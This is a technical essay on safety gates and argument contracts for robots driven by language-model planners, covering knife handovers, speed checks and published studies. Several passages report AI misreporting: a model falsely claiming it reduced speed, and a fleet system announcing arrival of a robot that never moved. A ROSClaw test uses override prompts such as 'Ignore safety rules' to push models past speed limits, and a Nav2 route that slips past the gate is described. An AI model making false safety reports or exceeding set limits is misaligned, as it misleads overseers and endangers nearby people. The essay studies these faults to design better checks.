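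Tulbure and colleagues measured how often a language model, GPT-4o, chooses a grip that stays out of the person's way. They gave it the positions of the object's parts, the part the person would hold, and a list of possible grips. When the parts were marked by hand and the correct human and robot parts were supplied, it chose a suitable grip in 98% of 240 cases. When the system had to find the parts, work out the task and generate the grips itself, the rate fell to 79%. A simple rule that avoided the person's part reached 74% with the same detected parts. Most of the possible improvement is therefore in the information the model receives, and ordinary code can choose the grip nearly as well.

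### Conditions on the final pose and on the whole path

The angle test leaves one rotation free, because an object can spin about the line between its handle and its body without changing *h*. For a mug, this matters. In *LLM-Handover*, the robot offered mugs with the handle towards the person and the opening facing down. It was the only object for which people had to adjust their grip more often than with the comparison system. One of Scheidemann and colleagues' participants also received an upside-down mug, and took it as a sign that the robot didn't understand the task. A second arrow, *u*, from the base of the mug to its opening, solves the problem:

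```
handle towards the person    h · r >= cos(30°)
opening upwards              u · z >= cos(tolerance)      z points straight up
```

For an empty mug, both conditions have to hold only at the end of the path. The robot may turn the mug over on the way, for example when taking it from a dish rack. A full mug has to stay upright from the moment the robot lifts it, so the second condition applies to every pose on the path.

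How far a full mug can safely tilt depends on its shape. A mug 8 cm wide with tea 2 cm below the rim spills at a tilt of about 27°. Accelerating at 1 m/s² tilts the tea's surface by another 6°, which leaves 21°. Software also checks a planned path only at intervals. If the gripper can turn at 57° per second and the software checks ten poses per second, the mug can tilt about 3° more between two checks than at either one. That leaves 18°, before any allowance for errors in the estimated pose or for sloshing.

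A knife may also need both kinds of condition, because the final test allows the arm to sweep the blade past the person as long as the handle comes round by the end. A designer could add that *h* · *r* must stay above zero whenever someone is within a metre, so the blade never points into the half of the room where the person is. Each condition of this kind leaves the motion planner fewer paths, and in a cluttered kitchen it may find none.

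Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, enforce conditions along the path with a safety filter, software that replaces each motion command from a human operator or a learned controller with the closest command that meets the constraints. The filter ran 45 times a second on a real arm. The language model GPT-4o determined beforehand which constraints applied, such as keeping a cup of water away from the space above a laptop, and whether the robot could freely rotate the object it held.

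Brunke and colleagues moved several objects by remote control, along 40 paths for each version of the filter. With a knife near balloons and paper towels, the arm broke a constraint 49% of the time without a filter and 31% of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the full filter, it broke no constraint with any object. But their mathematical definition of the semantic constraints covers only where the gripper may go. Rotation has a separate, softer rule, so this result is not evidence that a cup stayed upright.

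The rotation rule is soft because a strict one could leave the filter with no permitted command. The filter penalizes turning quickly and turning away from the orientation at pick-up, and balances these penalties against following the operator. In a simplified version with one axis, a steady command to tilt the cup ends at an angle proportional to the commanded speed, with no fixed maximum. In the experiment, the gripper typically turned 75% more slowly with a cup of water than with a dry sponge, but a cup can spill even when it is tilted slowly.

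The reference orientation has two drawbacks. If the robot picks up a mug that is lying on its side, the filter tries to keep it on its side. The filter also penalises turning an upright mug around its vertical axis, which spills nothing and may be necessary to turn the handle toward the person. The test on *u* · *z* avoids both problems, but it needs the direction of the mug's opening as an input.

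On a set of more than 50 constraints, GPT-4o identified 99% of those that applied, and 60% of the ones it listed were correct. Listing needless constraints is better than missing necessary ones, because needless constraints make a robot slower and clumsier, whereas a missed one can cause a spill. The 99% is probably too high, because Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt on the same set until they were satisfied with the accuracy.

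### Should the planner choose the orientation at all?

A designer can remove the planner's choice of which part to present instead of checking it. The call becomes `hand_over(object, recipient, speed, grip_force)`, and the skill selects the part based on the object. The contract then needs no rule against presenting the blade, because the planner has no argument for specifying it.

In *LLM-Handover*, the robot draws a line from its own grip to the place where it expects the person to grip, and points that line at the person. Of 75 handovers with a real arm, 83% succeeded and 4% failed because the system detected the object's parts incorrectly. In a study, 14 people had to adjust their grip in 14% of handovers, compared with 36% for a system that chose grips with less information about the person's task. Twelve of the 14 preferred *LLM-Handover*.

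Scheidemann and colleagues go further and match the orientation to the hand that the camera sees. They compared this with a method that presents objects by fixed rules, testing each method in 60 handovers with 12 people. With matching, the person could use the object without adjustment in 16 handovers, compared with 6 under the fixed rules. The person needed a large adjustment or couldn't use the object in 14, compared with 26. Neither study with participants included a knife, so the results concern comfort and usefulness more than the risk of a cut.

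Removing the argument leaves the choice entirely to the part detector, which may mix up the two ends. It also hides some planner errors from the developer, such as writing "blade" for a knife, which would otherwise have caused a refusal.

The skill also can't satisfy a legitimate request for another orientation. Someone who wants to tap in a nail with the handle of a screwdriver needs to take it by the shaft. *LLM-Handover* includes the person's task in the request, and a language model decides which part the person will hold. For the screwdriver task, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the right part in one of ten attempts and its o1-preview in all ten. For opening a jar with the handle of a spoon, GPT-4o never chose the right part and o1-preview chose it twice in ten attempts. Newer models may do better, but the designer would still have to test them on unusual tasks.

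If the planner does supply an orientation, it should name a direction and leave other software to calculate the rotation. When GPT-4V, a model from 2023, had to give the orientation directly, it succeeded in 9% of simulated tasks that required turning an object correctly. In *SoFar*, a vision-language model receives the detected directions and states where they should point, and ordinary code calculates the rotation. This raised the success rate to 57%. *SoFar* succeeded in only 26% when a simulated arm also had to carry out the movement, partly because some objects were hard to grip.

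The best choice for the kitchen robot depends on the object. No common task requires a person to take a bare knife by the blade, so the skill can always present the handle, regardless of the task. For a screwdriver or a spoon, a `purpose` argument with a short list of permitted values allows for unusual requests, and if the robot presents the wrong end, the person usually only has to turn the tool round.

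## What changes when the planner writes programs?

When the planner writes a program, the gate can't check every argument before the robot starts moving, because the program computes some values from sensor readings as it runs. Software can still inspect the program's text beforehand and reject a misspelt skill or an excessive grip force. The gate has to check everything else as the program makes each call, so it may refuse a call when the robot is already holding a knife.

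### Code as Policies and ProgPrompt

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, showed a language model a few instructions paired with robot code and asked it to write code for new instructions. For an instruction to move right until an apple came into view, the model wrote a loop that kept calling the object detector and set a sideways velocity of 0.1 m/s until the detector found an apple. The next instruction asked for the same thing faster and to the left, with a banana, and the model wrote 0.2 m/s, although the instruction didn't specify how much faster.

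Before running a program, the system checked that it contained no import statements, no names beginning with two underscores, and no calls to `exec` or `eval`, two Python functions that run text as code. These rules protect the computer but not the people near the robot, since a program that set a velocity of 10 m/s would have passed.

*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) had the model write preconditions into its programs. The prompt listed the available actions and objects, and its example plans contained assertions, which are statements that must be true before the next step. If an assertion fails, the plan runs a recovery step. For example, a plan asserts that the robot is close to the salmon before grabbing it, and runs `find` if it isn't. With GPT-3 on ten simulated household tasks, plans succeeded 34% of the time with assertions and 28% without. Results varied between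 runs by about as much as this difference, so the gain is uncertain.

An assertion resembles a precondition in a contract, but the planner writes it and can leave it out. In the simulation, a language model read a description of the scene and judged whether each assertion held. Singh and colleagues left assertions out of their tests on a real arm because of uncertainty about the scene.

Another early approach was to state the robot's limits in the prompt. *How to Prompt Your Robot* uses the example of a 1 m/s limit on total speed. A program that sets 0.8 m/s forwards and 0.8 m/s sideways breaks this limit even though each speed is below 1 m/s, because the combined speed is 1.13 m/s. A gate can enforce the limit with one line of arithmetic.

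### How current coding agents control robots

Today's systems usually let the model write a program, see what happened and write another. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this loop with 12 models on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. In each turn, the model writes a Python program, the system runs it to completion, and the model receives the program's printed output and any error messages. The scene is never reset during a trial, so each new program starts from wherever the last one left the robot.

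Successful agents printed where the cameras had located each object and compared the heights of two cubes to confirm that one was on top of the other. This printed feedback raised the success rate of most models. Adding raw camera images lowered it again, but adding a written description of what had changed in the scene raised it further.

Fu and colleagues also compared high-level functions, which resemble skills, with low-level ones that find objects in an image or calculate joint angles. When the models had only one attempt, success fell steadily as the functions became more basic. Seven of the researchers had written programs with the same functions, and after debugging, these programs succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. No model matched that rate in one attempt with the low-level functions.

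The best agent, CaP-Agent0, combined several candidate programs in each turn and could revise its work after seeing the result. Using only low-level functions, it matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. The human-written programs ran only once per trial, so part of this result comes from the agent's extra attempts. On harder tests that rearranged the objects or changed the instruction, its success rate was only 12% to 26%. The models included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have newer versions.

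This loop removes one weakness of the fixed programs that Ge and colleagues tested, which ran to the end without consulting the model. Within a turn, though, one program may still make many skill calls before the model receives any result.

Some developers use a coding agent only during preparation. In *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026), the agent writes a Python controller using ten demonstrations of a task and up to ten rounds of feedback from trial runs. The robot then runs the frozen program without calling a language model. Engineers can review and test this program like any other software, although the values it computes still depend on the camera images.

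### A program that computes its own speed

Someone asks the kitchen robot to pass over all the knives, and the planner writes this program:

```
 1  for knife in find_objects("knife"):
 2      pick(knife, "blade", "hand_over")
 3      hand = find_hand("person_1")
 4      while hand is None:
 5          wait(0.5)
 6          hand = find_hand("person_1")
 7      gap = distance(knife, hand)
 8      speed = 0.5 * gap
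 9      hand_over(knife, "person_1", speed, 15, "handle")
10  say("You have all the knives.")
```

The rule on line 8 is broadly sensible because it slows the robot as the hand gets closer. At 40 cm it gives 0.2 m/s, which the contract allows. At 70 cm it gives 0.35 m/s, above the knife limit of 0.25 m/s, and at 8 cm it gives 0.04 m/s, below the minimum of 0.05 m/s. A reader can't tell from the program text which of these speeds the robot will request.

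| Part of the program | What a checker can establish beforehand | What it can't know until the program runs |
|---|---|---|
| Function names | Each function exists and gets the right number of arguments | Whether the arm can carry out the call |
| `15` and `"handle"` | Both values meet the contract | Nothing further |
| `"person_1"` | The scene record contains this person now | Whether the person is still there at line 9 |
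| `knife` | It comes from `find_objects` | Which knives the camera finds, if any |
| The `while` loop | `hand` has a value by line 7 | Whether the loop ever ends |
| `speed` | It is a number | Whether it is within the limit |

Checking names beforehand is especially useful in Python because Python looks up a function only when it runs the line that calls it. If the planner had written `hand_ovr` on line 9, the program would have failed after the robot picked up the first knife.

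A planner that writes programs can call instructions that don't exist. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs in RAPID, the language of ABB's industrial robots. Without access to manuals or sample code, the model produced five complete programs, but only one passed a check of its content. Typical faults included instructions that RAPID doesn't have, such as `DIRead`. When the system supplied relevant passages and examples, all 21 programs in a separate set passed a check of their structure. A reviewing step still flagged four of the ten programs it examined, some for missing tools or excessive speed.

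### Checking computed values in advance

A checker can sometimes set bounds on a value that it can't predict. Interval analysis follows the possible range of each variable through the program's arithmetic. If the distance sensor reports between 0 and 3 metres, line 8 can produce any speed from 0 to 1.5 m/s, so the checker warns that line 9 may break the contract. The planner could then replace line 8 with:

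```
speed = max(0.05, min(0.25, 0.5 * gap))
```

The result now lies between 0.05 and 0.25 for every distance, and the checker can prove this without running anything.

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) applies this method to control code that a language model wrote for an industrial setting. The code passed eight of nine interval analysis checks, and the other gave a warning. Z3, a solver for logical formulas, then proved three safety properties for all valid inputs. Z3 couldn't handle some of the more complex numerical operations, so the paper used random tests with 207 inputs for those, which can find errors but can't rule them out.

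These proofs depend on the stated input ranges. A faulty sensor may return "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. Standard JSON has no way to write this value, so a planner that sends its calls as JSON can't produce it, but a program can. Every comparison with it is false, including "greater than 0.25". A gate that refuses a call only if the speed is greater than the limit would therefore accept it. Reversing the test solves the problem:

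```
if not (0.05 <= speed <= limit):
    refuse("speed", limit)
```

Checks made before a program runs also tend to miss errors in its logic. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that such tools mainly find local weaknesses in the wording of code and miss most faults in logic, configuration and run-time behaviour. That finding concerns ordinary software, and a robot adds further unknowns. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation, notes that code is symbolic, while a robot's motion is continuous and depends on contact and calibration.

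A robot needs checks both before and during execution. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, which uses the Z3 solver to check a plan against a contract before execution and then monitors conditions while the robot's code runs.

### A refusal halfway through

Suppose the camera finds two knives. The person's hand is 40 cm away during the first handover, which succeeds. The robot picks up the second knife, but the person has stepped back and their hand is now 70 cm away. Line 8 gives a speed of 0.35 m/s, the gate rejects the call, and the program stops with the knife in the gripper.

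A skill call may be refused partway through a task, for example while the robot is holding a knife. A planner that issues one call at a time can take the refusal into account when it chooses the next step. A program has no next step for this situation unless the model wrote one in advance. The robot can sometimes put an object back, but it can't undo pouring water, so the program can't always restore the earlier state as a database does when it cancels a half-finished transaction.

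Zhou and colleagues had a simulated robot build a pyramid of 14 blocks in a loop. In one attempt it placed six blocks before a wrist joint went out of range. They could reset the simulator, but in a factory those six blocks would be on the pallet and the corrected program would have to start from there. The agents in *CaP-X* also have to continue from the current scene, because it isn't reset between programs. If the kitchen planner corrects line 8 and runs the whole program again, line 2 will command the robot to pick up a knife while it is still holding one.

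A designer can make such stops rarer by requiring programs to do as much sensing and checking as possible before the robot first moves. Here, the program could find the person's hand and test the speed before picking up each knife. The person may still move afterwards, so the robot also needs a fixed routine for stopping with something in its gripper. With a knife, the robot might hold still while anyone is within reach, then set the knife down on a clear part of the worktop. This routine belongs in the robot's own software, because a generated program may omit it.

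### Error handling that hides a refusal

In Python, a refused call usually raises an exception, an error that stops the program unless some other code catches it. Programmers often catch exceptions so that one failure doesn't end the whole job. The planner might write line 9 like this:

```
try:
    hand_over(knife, "person_1", speed, 15, "handle")
except Exception:
    pass
```

Python's `pass` statement does nothing, and the program carries on. If the gate refuses the second knife, the program reaches line 10 and announces that the person has all the knives, while one is still in the gripper. An agent like those in *CaP-X* learns what happened from printed output and error messages, but neither would show the refusal here.

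The result is much the same if `hand_over` returns "false" instead of raising an exception. Nothing forces the program to check the return value, so it moves on to the next knife with the gripper still full.

The gate should therefore keep its own record of refusals and send it directly to the planner. The gate should also be able to end the program from outside, with a signal that the program can't catch. Developers can exempt particular skills so that programs continue after minor refusals, but they shouldn't exempt handovers with a blade.

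### Access to lower-level commands

A contract on `hand_over` applies only to calls to `hand_over`, so it doesn't limit a program that sets the arm's velocity or joint angles directly. A generated program must therefore have access only to movement commands that have their own limits. A simple way to arrange this is to run the program in a separate process whose only connection to the robot is the gate.

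The requirement also covers functions that the model writes. *Code as Policies* has the model write any undefined function that a program calls, and CaP-Agent0 draws on a library of nine functions taken from earlier successful programs. Such a function has no contract when first written, so its safety depends entirely on the limits on the commands it calls.

Fu and colleagues argue that giving an agent only fixed high-level functions limits what it can do, and they recommend judging agents mainly on their work with low-level ones. With repeated feedback, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well with low-level functions as with high-level ones. However, one of their examples of the extra flexibility, a program that tries another way of finding an object when the first fails, needs low-level access to perception but not to the motors. A designer could offer the full set of camera functions and allow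 movement only through skills, provided that the program can't change the scene record the gate relies on.

### VeBot: a restricted language with checks in stages

Another option is to give the model a smaller language than Python. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, built a system called VeBot around a language they designed for the purpose. Each instruction is a robot action followed by its values, and programs can also contain variables, conditions and loops. A short program looks like this:

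```
slam;
goto 1, 4, 90;
items = get_objects;
if "cup" in items:
    grasp "cup";
```

The instruction `slam` starts the software that maps the room and tracks the robot's position. The numbers after `goto` are a position and a heading.

Before the program runs, a compiler checks its spelling and grammar, then its meaning. Every variable must have a value before it is used, and every argument must have the right type and lie within a valid range. For example, the gripper opening must be between 0 and 0.8, and the distance for `backward` can't be negative. The compiler also checks order, so `goto` is valid only after `slam`. It reports all errors in one pass, with line numbers and causes, and the model corrects the program.

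VeBot then checks the program against the robot's current map, one segment at a time. It tests whether a path is clear, whether a destination is reachable, and whether an object the robot must grasp is within the arm's workspace. If an instruction passes, VeBot updates its prediction of where the robot will be and checks the next one. It stops at anything it can't determine yet, such as a condition that depends on what the camera will see. The robot runs the approved segment, and VeBot resumes checking with the new information. If a destination lies in an unmapped area, the robot first drives to the nearest reachable point on the map and looks again.

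Checking the program one segment at a time works better than a single check at the start when there are objects the robot hasn't seen yet. But earlier segments have already run when VeBot rejects a later one, so the robot may be holding something while the model rewrites the rest. VeBot also checks each segment against predictions, so an obstacle that moves after the check can make an approved instruction unsafe. Nie and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

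They tested VeBot on 35 simulated household tasks with five models. It succeeded on more than 88% of tasks with every model, which means at least 31 of the 35. They compared it with *Code as Policies*, with a version of it that returned Python's error messages to the model, and with *ProgPrompt*. None of these reached 60%. On a real wheeled robot with an arm, they ran 15 tasks in a single room:

| Model | *Code as Policies* | With Python's error messages | *ProgPrompt* | VeBot |
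|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | 20% | 33% | 33% | 80% |
| Qwen-14B | 27% | 47% | 47% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33% | 40% | 47% | 87% |
| Qwen-32B | 33% | 40% | 53% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 47% | 53% | 93% |

The smallest model with VeBot did better than GPT-4o with any of the alternatives, so the checks and error messages made more difference than model size. VeBot also needed fewer repairs. With Qwen-8B on the real robot, it averaged 1.9, compared with 4.0 for plain error messages and 3.4 for *ProgPrompt*.

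The study counted a task as a success if the program ran without errors after at most five repairs, or on the first attempt for *Code as Policies*. A program could meet this standard without doing what the user asked, for example by driving the robot to the wrong room and picking up the wrong bottle. The study didn't test the parts of VeBot separately, so some of the gain may come from the simpler language rather than from the checks. None of the checks covers contact force or people, and the paper describes no rule that depends on an object's class.

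The comparison with *ProgPrompt* suggests that developers should write the checks. Nie and colleagues report that the models' assertions were often incomplete and left critical instructions unchecked. In VeBot, as with an argument contract, developers attach the conditions to each instruction, so every `grasp` gets its check even if the model doesn't write one.

A system can also restrict the form of the whole program, which is broader than limiting the arguments to each skill call. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes Code-BT, which turns generated programs into behaviour trees to constrain how they run.

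### PRoC3S: searching for values that satisfy the constraints

A planner can also leave the exact numbers open. In *Trust the PRoC3S* (Curtis, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 writes a program with unknown values and a range for each one. Other software draws random values from the ranges, runs the resulting plan in a simulator, and tests it for collisions, unreachable positions, and unstable grasps or placements. It keeps the first plan that breaks no constraint.

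In one example, the robot has to put a green block into a bowl. The model writes a plan to pick up the block and place it up to 4 cm from the centre of the bowl in each direction, and a search chooses the exact offset. An orange block sits on the green one, so the gripper hits the orange block whatever offset the search tries. The system reports which step failed and why, and the model writes a new plan that moves the orange block first.

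PRoC3S had an average success rate of 73% on ten simulated tasks, with ten runs each, compared with 22% for *Code as Policies* and 32% for a method that had the model choose the numbers itself, with feedback. Without feedback to the model, PRoC3S's success rate fell to 46%, so the search accounts for only part of the gain.

For the knife, the model might propose any speed between 0.05 and 0.60 m/s. If the knife rule is one of the constraints, about 36% of speeds drawn at random will satisfy it, so the search will find one almost immediately, even if the model has no information about the limit. But if the designer forgot to include the rule, the search may well return 0.5 m/s, because it tests only the constraints on its list.

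The simulator can also be wrong. On a real arm, PRoC3S completed 14 of 20 runs. In one of the six failures it found no plan in time, and the other five came from failed grasps or collisions during plans that had passed in simulation. Curtis and colleagues state that the method doesn't guarantee a sound plan, and their results support this, although an outside researcher quoted in MIT EECS's *Teaching a robot its limits, to complete open-ended tasks safely* says it ensures "verifiably safe and correct actions". A gate would still have to check the chosen values when the robot makes the call.

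### RoboCritics: checking the motion instead of the arguments

Kim, White and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCritics*, ignore the arguments and examine the motion that a program produces. Their system runs the program on a model of the robot and records the position of every part of the arm over time. Five pieces of software, which they call critics, then look for particular faults:

- collisions between the gripper and objects
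- parts of the arm that move too fast
- fast movement in the direction the fingers point, which could spear someone
- gaps between parts of the arm that could trap a hand
- motion that takes up too much of the workspace

If a critic finds a fault, the user can press a button that sends an explanation to the language model, GPT-4o, which rewrites the program.

This method can catch errors that testing the arguments cannot, such as a skill converting a speed wrongly or an elbow moving much faster than the gripper.

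Kim and colleagues compared the critics with the same rules written into the prompt, using three tasks and up to five attempts at each. With the rules in the prompt, the model often stopped early and called its program safe, although the motion contained collisions or excessive speeds. In one case it wrote that it had reduced the speed for safety. These programs averaged 6.3 out of 10, while programs revised with the critics' feedback averaged 7.7. The critics also calculated the scores, which favours programs revised to satisfy them. The false safety claims are stronger evidence, because they show that a model's own report can't replace a check.

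In a study with 18 people, those who had the critics wrote programs that scored about 1.2 points higher on each of the two easier tasks. On the hardest task, the difference wasn't statistically significant. One participant admitted to pressing the fix button without studying the result. Another found that a fix kept the arm from hitting an object but left the arm stuck, when it could have moved over the object. The critics also detected gaps that could trap a hand, but the model had trouble removing them, partly because the few functions it could use gave it little control over the arm's shape.

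The spearing critic comes closest to what a knife handover needs, but it checks only the direction of the fingers. RoboCritics doesn't model the shape of a held object, so it would miss a blade sticking out sideways. The simulated room is also fixed and contains no moving person. Checking the motion therefore complements the contract's knife rule but can't replace it.

### Correcting programs in a simulator

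Simulation can also show that an argument contract lacks a rule. Zhou and colleagues' robot placed boxes on a pallet with a suction cup, and its program released each box with the cup at a fixed offset of 40 mm. That offset was right for boxes 100 mm tall, but when the program reused it for boxes 200 mm tall, the release point was 60 mm below the top of the box, and the cup failed to let go.

The program was well formed and the arm could reach every position, so the structural checks passed. The simulator showed the fault because the box kept moving with the cup after the suction was off. The corrected offset was 140 mm, the original 40 mm plus the 100 mm difference in height.

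After finding such a fault, a designer can add a relational rule to the contract, such as requiring the release point to be 40 mm above the top of the box. If the scene record contains each box's height, the gate can then reject the wrong offset without rerunning the simulation.

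## How do planners behave when a call is refused?

After a refusal, a planner may correct the fault, send the same call again, or switch to a different task that the gate accepts. Its response depends on the model and on how much information the gate returns. Instead of refusing, the gate can also clamp a value, correct the call without reporting the change, or refer the call to a person.

Suppose the planner asks to hand over the knife at 0.27 m/s, slightly above the limit of 0.25 m/s:

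| Gate's response | What the robot does | What the planner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse with a reason | Nothing yet | The limit for a knife is 0.25 m/s |
| Clamp and report it | Hands over the knife at 0.25 m/s | The skill ran at 0.25 m/s |
| Correct silently | Hands over the knife at 0.25 m/s | Nothing |
| Ask a person | Waits | The person's answer |

### When is clamping harmless?

Clamping works well for this call. The lower speed adds only about a tenth of a second over the last 40 centimetres. A refusal would take longer, because the planner would have to produce a new call. The models in *ROSClaw* took an average of 1.3 to 2.3 seconds per turn.

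Clamping a grip force can make the robot drop what it is holding. Suppose the robot holds a 1.8 kg casserole dish with two fingers that each press with 32 N, and the planner passes the same force to `hand_over`, whose contract allows at most 25 N. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, two fingers pressing with 25 N can support 2 × 0.3 × 25 = 15 N, but the dish weighs about 17.6 N. If the gate clamps the force to 25 N, the skill loosens the grip and the dish slips out. If the gate refuses the call, the dish stays in the gripper and the planner can have the robot set it down on the worktop.

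The nearest permitted value can also be more dangerous than the requested one. The program that set the knife's speed from its distance to the person's hand computed 0.04 m/s when the hand was 8 cm away. The contract's minimum is 0.05 m/s, so clamping would make the knife move faster than requested when it was close to the person.

Lowering a speed can change the task too, if the call sets a speed for a fixed time. A mobile robot told to drive at 1.2 m/s for five seconds should cover 6 metres, but if its speed is clamped to 1 m/s, it stops a metre short. The problem is worse when the robot is turning, because a gate that clamps only the forward speed also changes the robot's path. A robot that drives at 2 m/s while turning at 1 radian per second follows a circle with a radius of 2 metres. At 1 m/s, the radius shrinks to 1 metre, and the robot may hit the corner it was supposed to go around.

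A designer can therefore allow clamping where it always makes the motion safer and the task still succeeds at the clamped value. Handover speed meets both conditions if the gate only lowers it. Grip force doesn't, because too little is as dangerous as too much.

*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that comes close to comparing refusal with clamping. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot by choosing target poses for its gripper. When the software could not find joint angles that matched a pose closely enough, one version of the system refused the target and asked for another, while a second moved the arm approximately and let the model correct the difference. A third version also refused such targets but no longer gave the model a summary of how the arm's actual motion differed from the requested one. Each version attempted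 the same ten tasks once.

| | Refuses | Moves approximately | Refuses, without the motion summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Model decisions per task | 16.7 | 46.9 | 35.6 |
| Minutes per task | 32.5 | 48.3 | 58.3 |
| Motion steps per task | 119 | 160 | 146 |

The differences in tasks completed are too small to mean much, but the differences in effort are larger. Approximate motion needed nearly three times as many decisions as refusal, although one or two long runs could account for much of that difference. Huang and colleagues also stopped counting after 30 refusals in a run, so their results may understate the effort that refusing takes.

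Without the motion summary, the model needed about twice as many decisions, even though it still received camera images and the arm's measured position. A gate that clamps an argument should therefore report the value it used. The errors in this test were in the arm's position, and the model could correct them on its next move, but it can't correct a grip force after a dish has fallen.

### Silent corrections

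Schroder, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *SHRIMP*, describe a system that corrects plans automatically. A user types a request for two robot arms at a kitchen table, and the language model GPT-5.1 writes a plan that includes the position for each movement. Software then predicts where the grippers and objects will be at each step and makes three kinds of correction:

- If a planned position would leave the gripper too far from the object it should grasp, the software replaces the position with the one from the camera.
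- If the two grippers would come too close together, it inserts movements that pull them back.
- If an arm or the object it holds would hit something on the way, it raises the path.

Replacing the position makes sense when the planner has only got a number wrong, because the camera has measured where the object is. But the plan identifies the object by both name and position, and replacing the position is correct only if the name is right. If the planner means the spoon and gives the spoon's position but writes `knife_2`, the robot will pick up the knife, whereas refusing the call would have exposed the contradiction.

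Camera-based object detection can also be wrong. Schroder and colleagues had to keep adjusting the window blinds during their study because changes in the light affected detection. Raising a knife's path to clear a tall jug could also create a new hazard by bringing the knife close to the face of someone sitting at the table.

The paper mentions no message to the user or the planner about these corrections. Users can inspect the plan and watch it in simulation before the real arms move, so they may notice a bad result, but they would have no sign that the software caused it rather than the language model.

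Whether a silent correction changes the task depends on how much freedom the original request left. Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, recorded good and bad cases in a simulated fleet of twenty robots. In one mission, two robots had to deliver to the same point, and the software moved their destinations 75 cm in opposite directions. This was harmless because a delivery counted anywhere within 1.5 metres of the original point. The fleet completed eight of nine tasks in each of two runs before the developers added this correction, and all nine in each of three runs afterwards. Other parts of the system also changed between those runs, so the improvement may have another cause.

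In a different mission, the path-planning software replaced a blocked destination with a free spot nearby. This left a robot 1.97 metres from its place in a formation that allowed an error of 0.5 metres. The mission program detected this only when the step timed out. Earlier in the same run, the software had dropped one robot from the plan after a problem and then reported "All agents arrived", although that robot was still at its starting position.

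Tuzov and colleagues recommend listing separately which robots the user requested, which the software planned for, which it skipped and which arrived. A kitchen robot could similarly record each argument's requested value, the value the skill used and the reason for any change. The contract could also state how much the gate may change an argument, for example by moving the spot where a cup goes by up to 5 cm.

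A log of repairs is not enough if the final status leaves out rejected actions. *Ego2World* (2026) builds simulated kitchens from cooking videos. When an action fails its check, the system can run repair steps and retry the original action. It labels these repairs in its log, so a developer can trace them. But it marks a set of actions as "completed" once none are left to try, even if the simulator rejected some of them.

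### How often do models exceed the limits?

*ROSClaw*, published in March 2026, measured how often four models proposed calls that its gate refused. Each model controlled the same wheeled robot, and the prompt stated the robot's limits of 1.0 m/s for driving and 1.5 radians per second for turning. Each model received ten instructions that pressed for unsafe behaviour, such as "Ignore safety rules", and each instruction was repeated ten times. The gate refused calls that exceeded the speed limits and calls to parts of the robot's software that the models weren't allowed to use.

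| Model | Trials with at least one refusal | Average refusals in those trials | Typical excess over the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 2.0 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 2.3 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 2.5 | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 2.8 | 57% |

The highest rate is 4.8 times the lowest. Without Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model that was weaker on most of the tasks, the ratio is 3.4. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 could be due to chance. The models ranked in the same order on a four-legged robot and a humanoid, except that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were again close. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the ranking matters less than the spread. Switching to another model may give the gate several times as much work.

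Trials with one refusal usually had at least one more. Some of these later calls may have been attempts at something different, so they alone don't show that the models ignored the reason for the first refusal. The evidence is clearer in the ordinary tasks, where the models sometimes kept resending a refused command with the same values. These loops accounted for 19% of failures overall, 4% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 31% of Llama 4 Maverick's.

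The paper reports that the gate stopped 100% of the forbidden calls, but the researchers counted a call as forbidden only if the gate had refused it. The figure would therefore be 100% even if the gate had accepted dangerous calls.

The speed guarantee also covers only commands that set the robot's speed directly. The models could also send a destination to Nav2, a widely used navigation system, which set the speed. The gate checked that the model was allowed to use Nav2 and logged the request, but it didn't check how fast Nav2 would drive. If someone had set Nav2's maximum to 1.2 m/s, a model could have exceeded the limit by requesting a destination, perhaps unintentionally. The gate did stop the models from changing the robot's settings, so they couldn't raise Nav2's maximum themselves.

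The researchers also compared their system with ROSA, a similar framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Both ran GPT-5.2 with the same enforced limits. In half the tests, the model could also read the limits.

| Framework | Limits shown to the model | Ordinary tasks completed | Unsafe prompts with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSClaw | Yes | 84.0% | 9% |
| ROSClaw | No | 82.5% | 12% |
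| ROSA | Yes | 75.5% | 14% |
| ROSA | No | 73.0% | 22% |

Both frameworks had fewer refusals when the prompt stated the limits. Each percentage for unsafe prompts comes from 100 trials, so neither difference is conclusive on its own, but both are in the same direction, and stating a limit in the prompt takes almost no effort. The researchers suggest that ROSClaw's error messages contributed to its better results, but they didn't test the messages separately.

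### Plans that pass but do something else

A planner can satisfy the gate and still fail the user. Salfity and colleagues measured both outcomes in their study of behaviour trees. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma4:31b, a smaller model that runs on a local computer. In some tests, the models also received templates, which are ready-made pieces of a tree for common patterns such as searching several places in turn. These are the results for the main set of 60 simulated tasks:

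| Model | Templates | First tree valid | Task achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | No | 98% | 93% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| Gemma4:31b | No | 85% | 50% |
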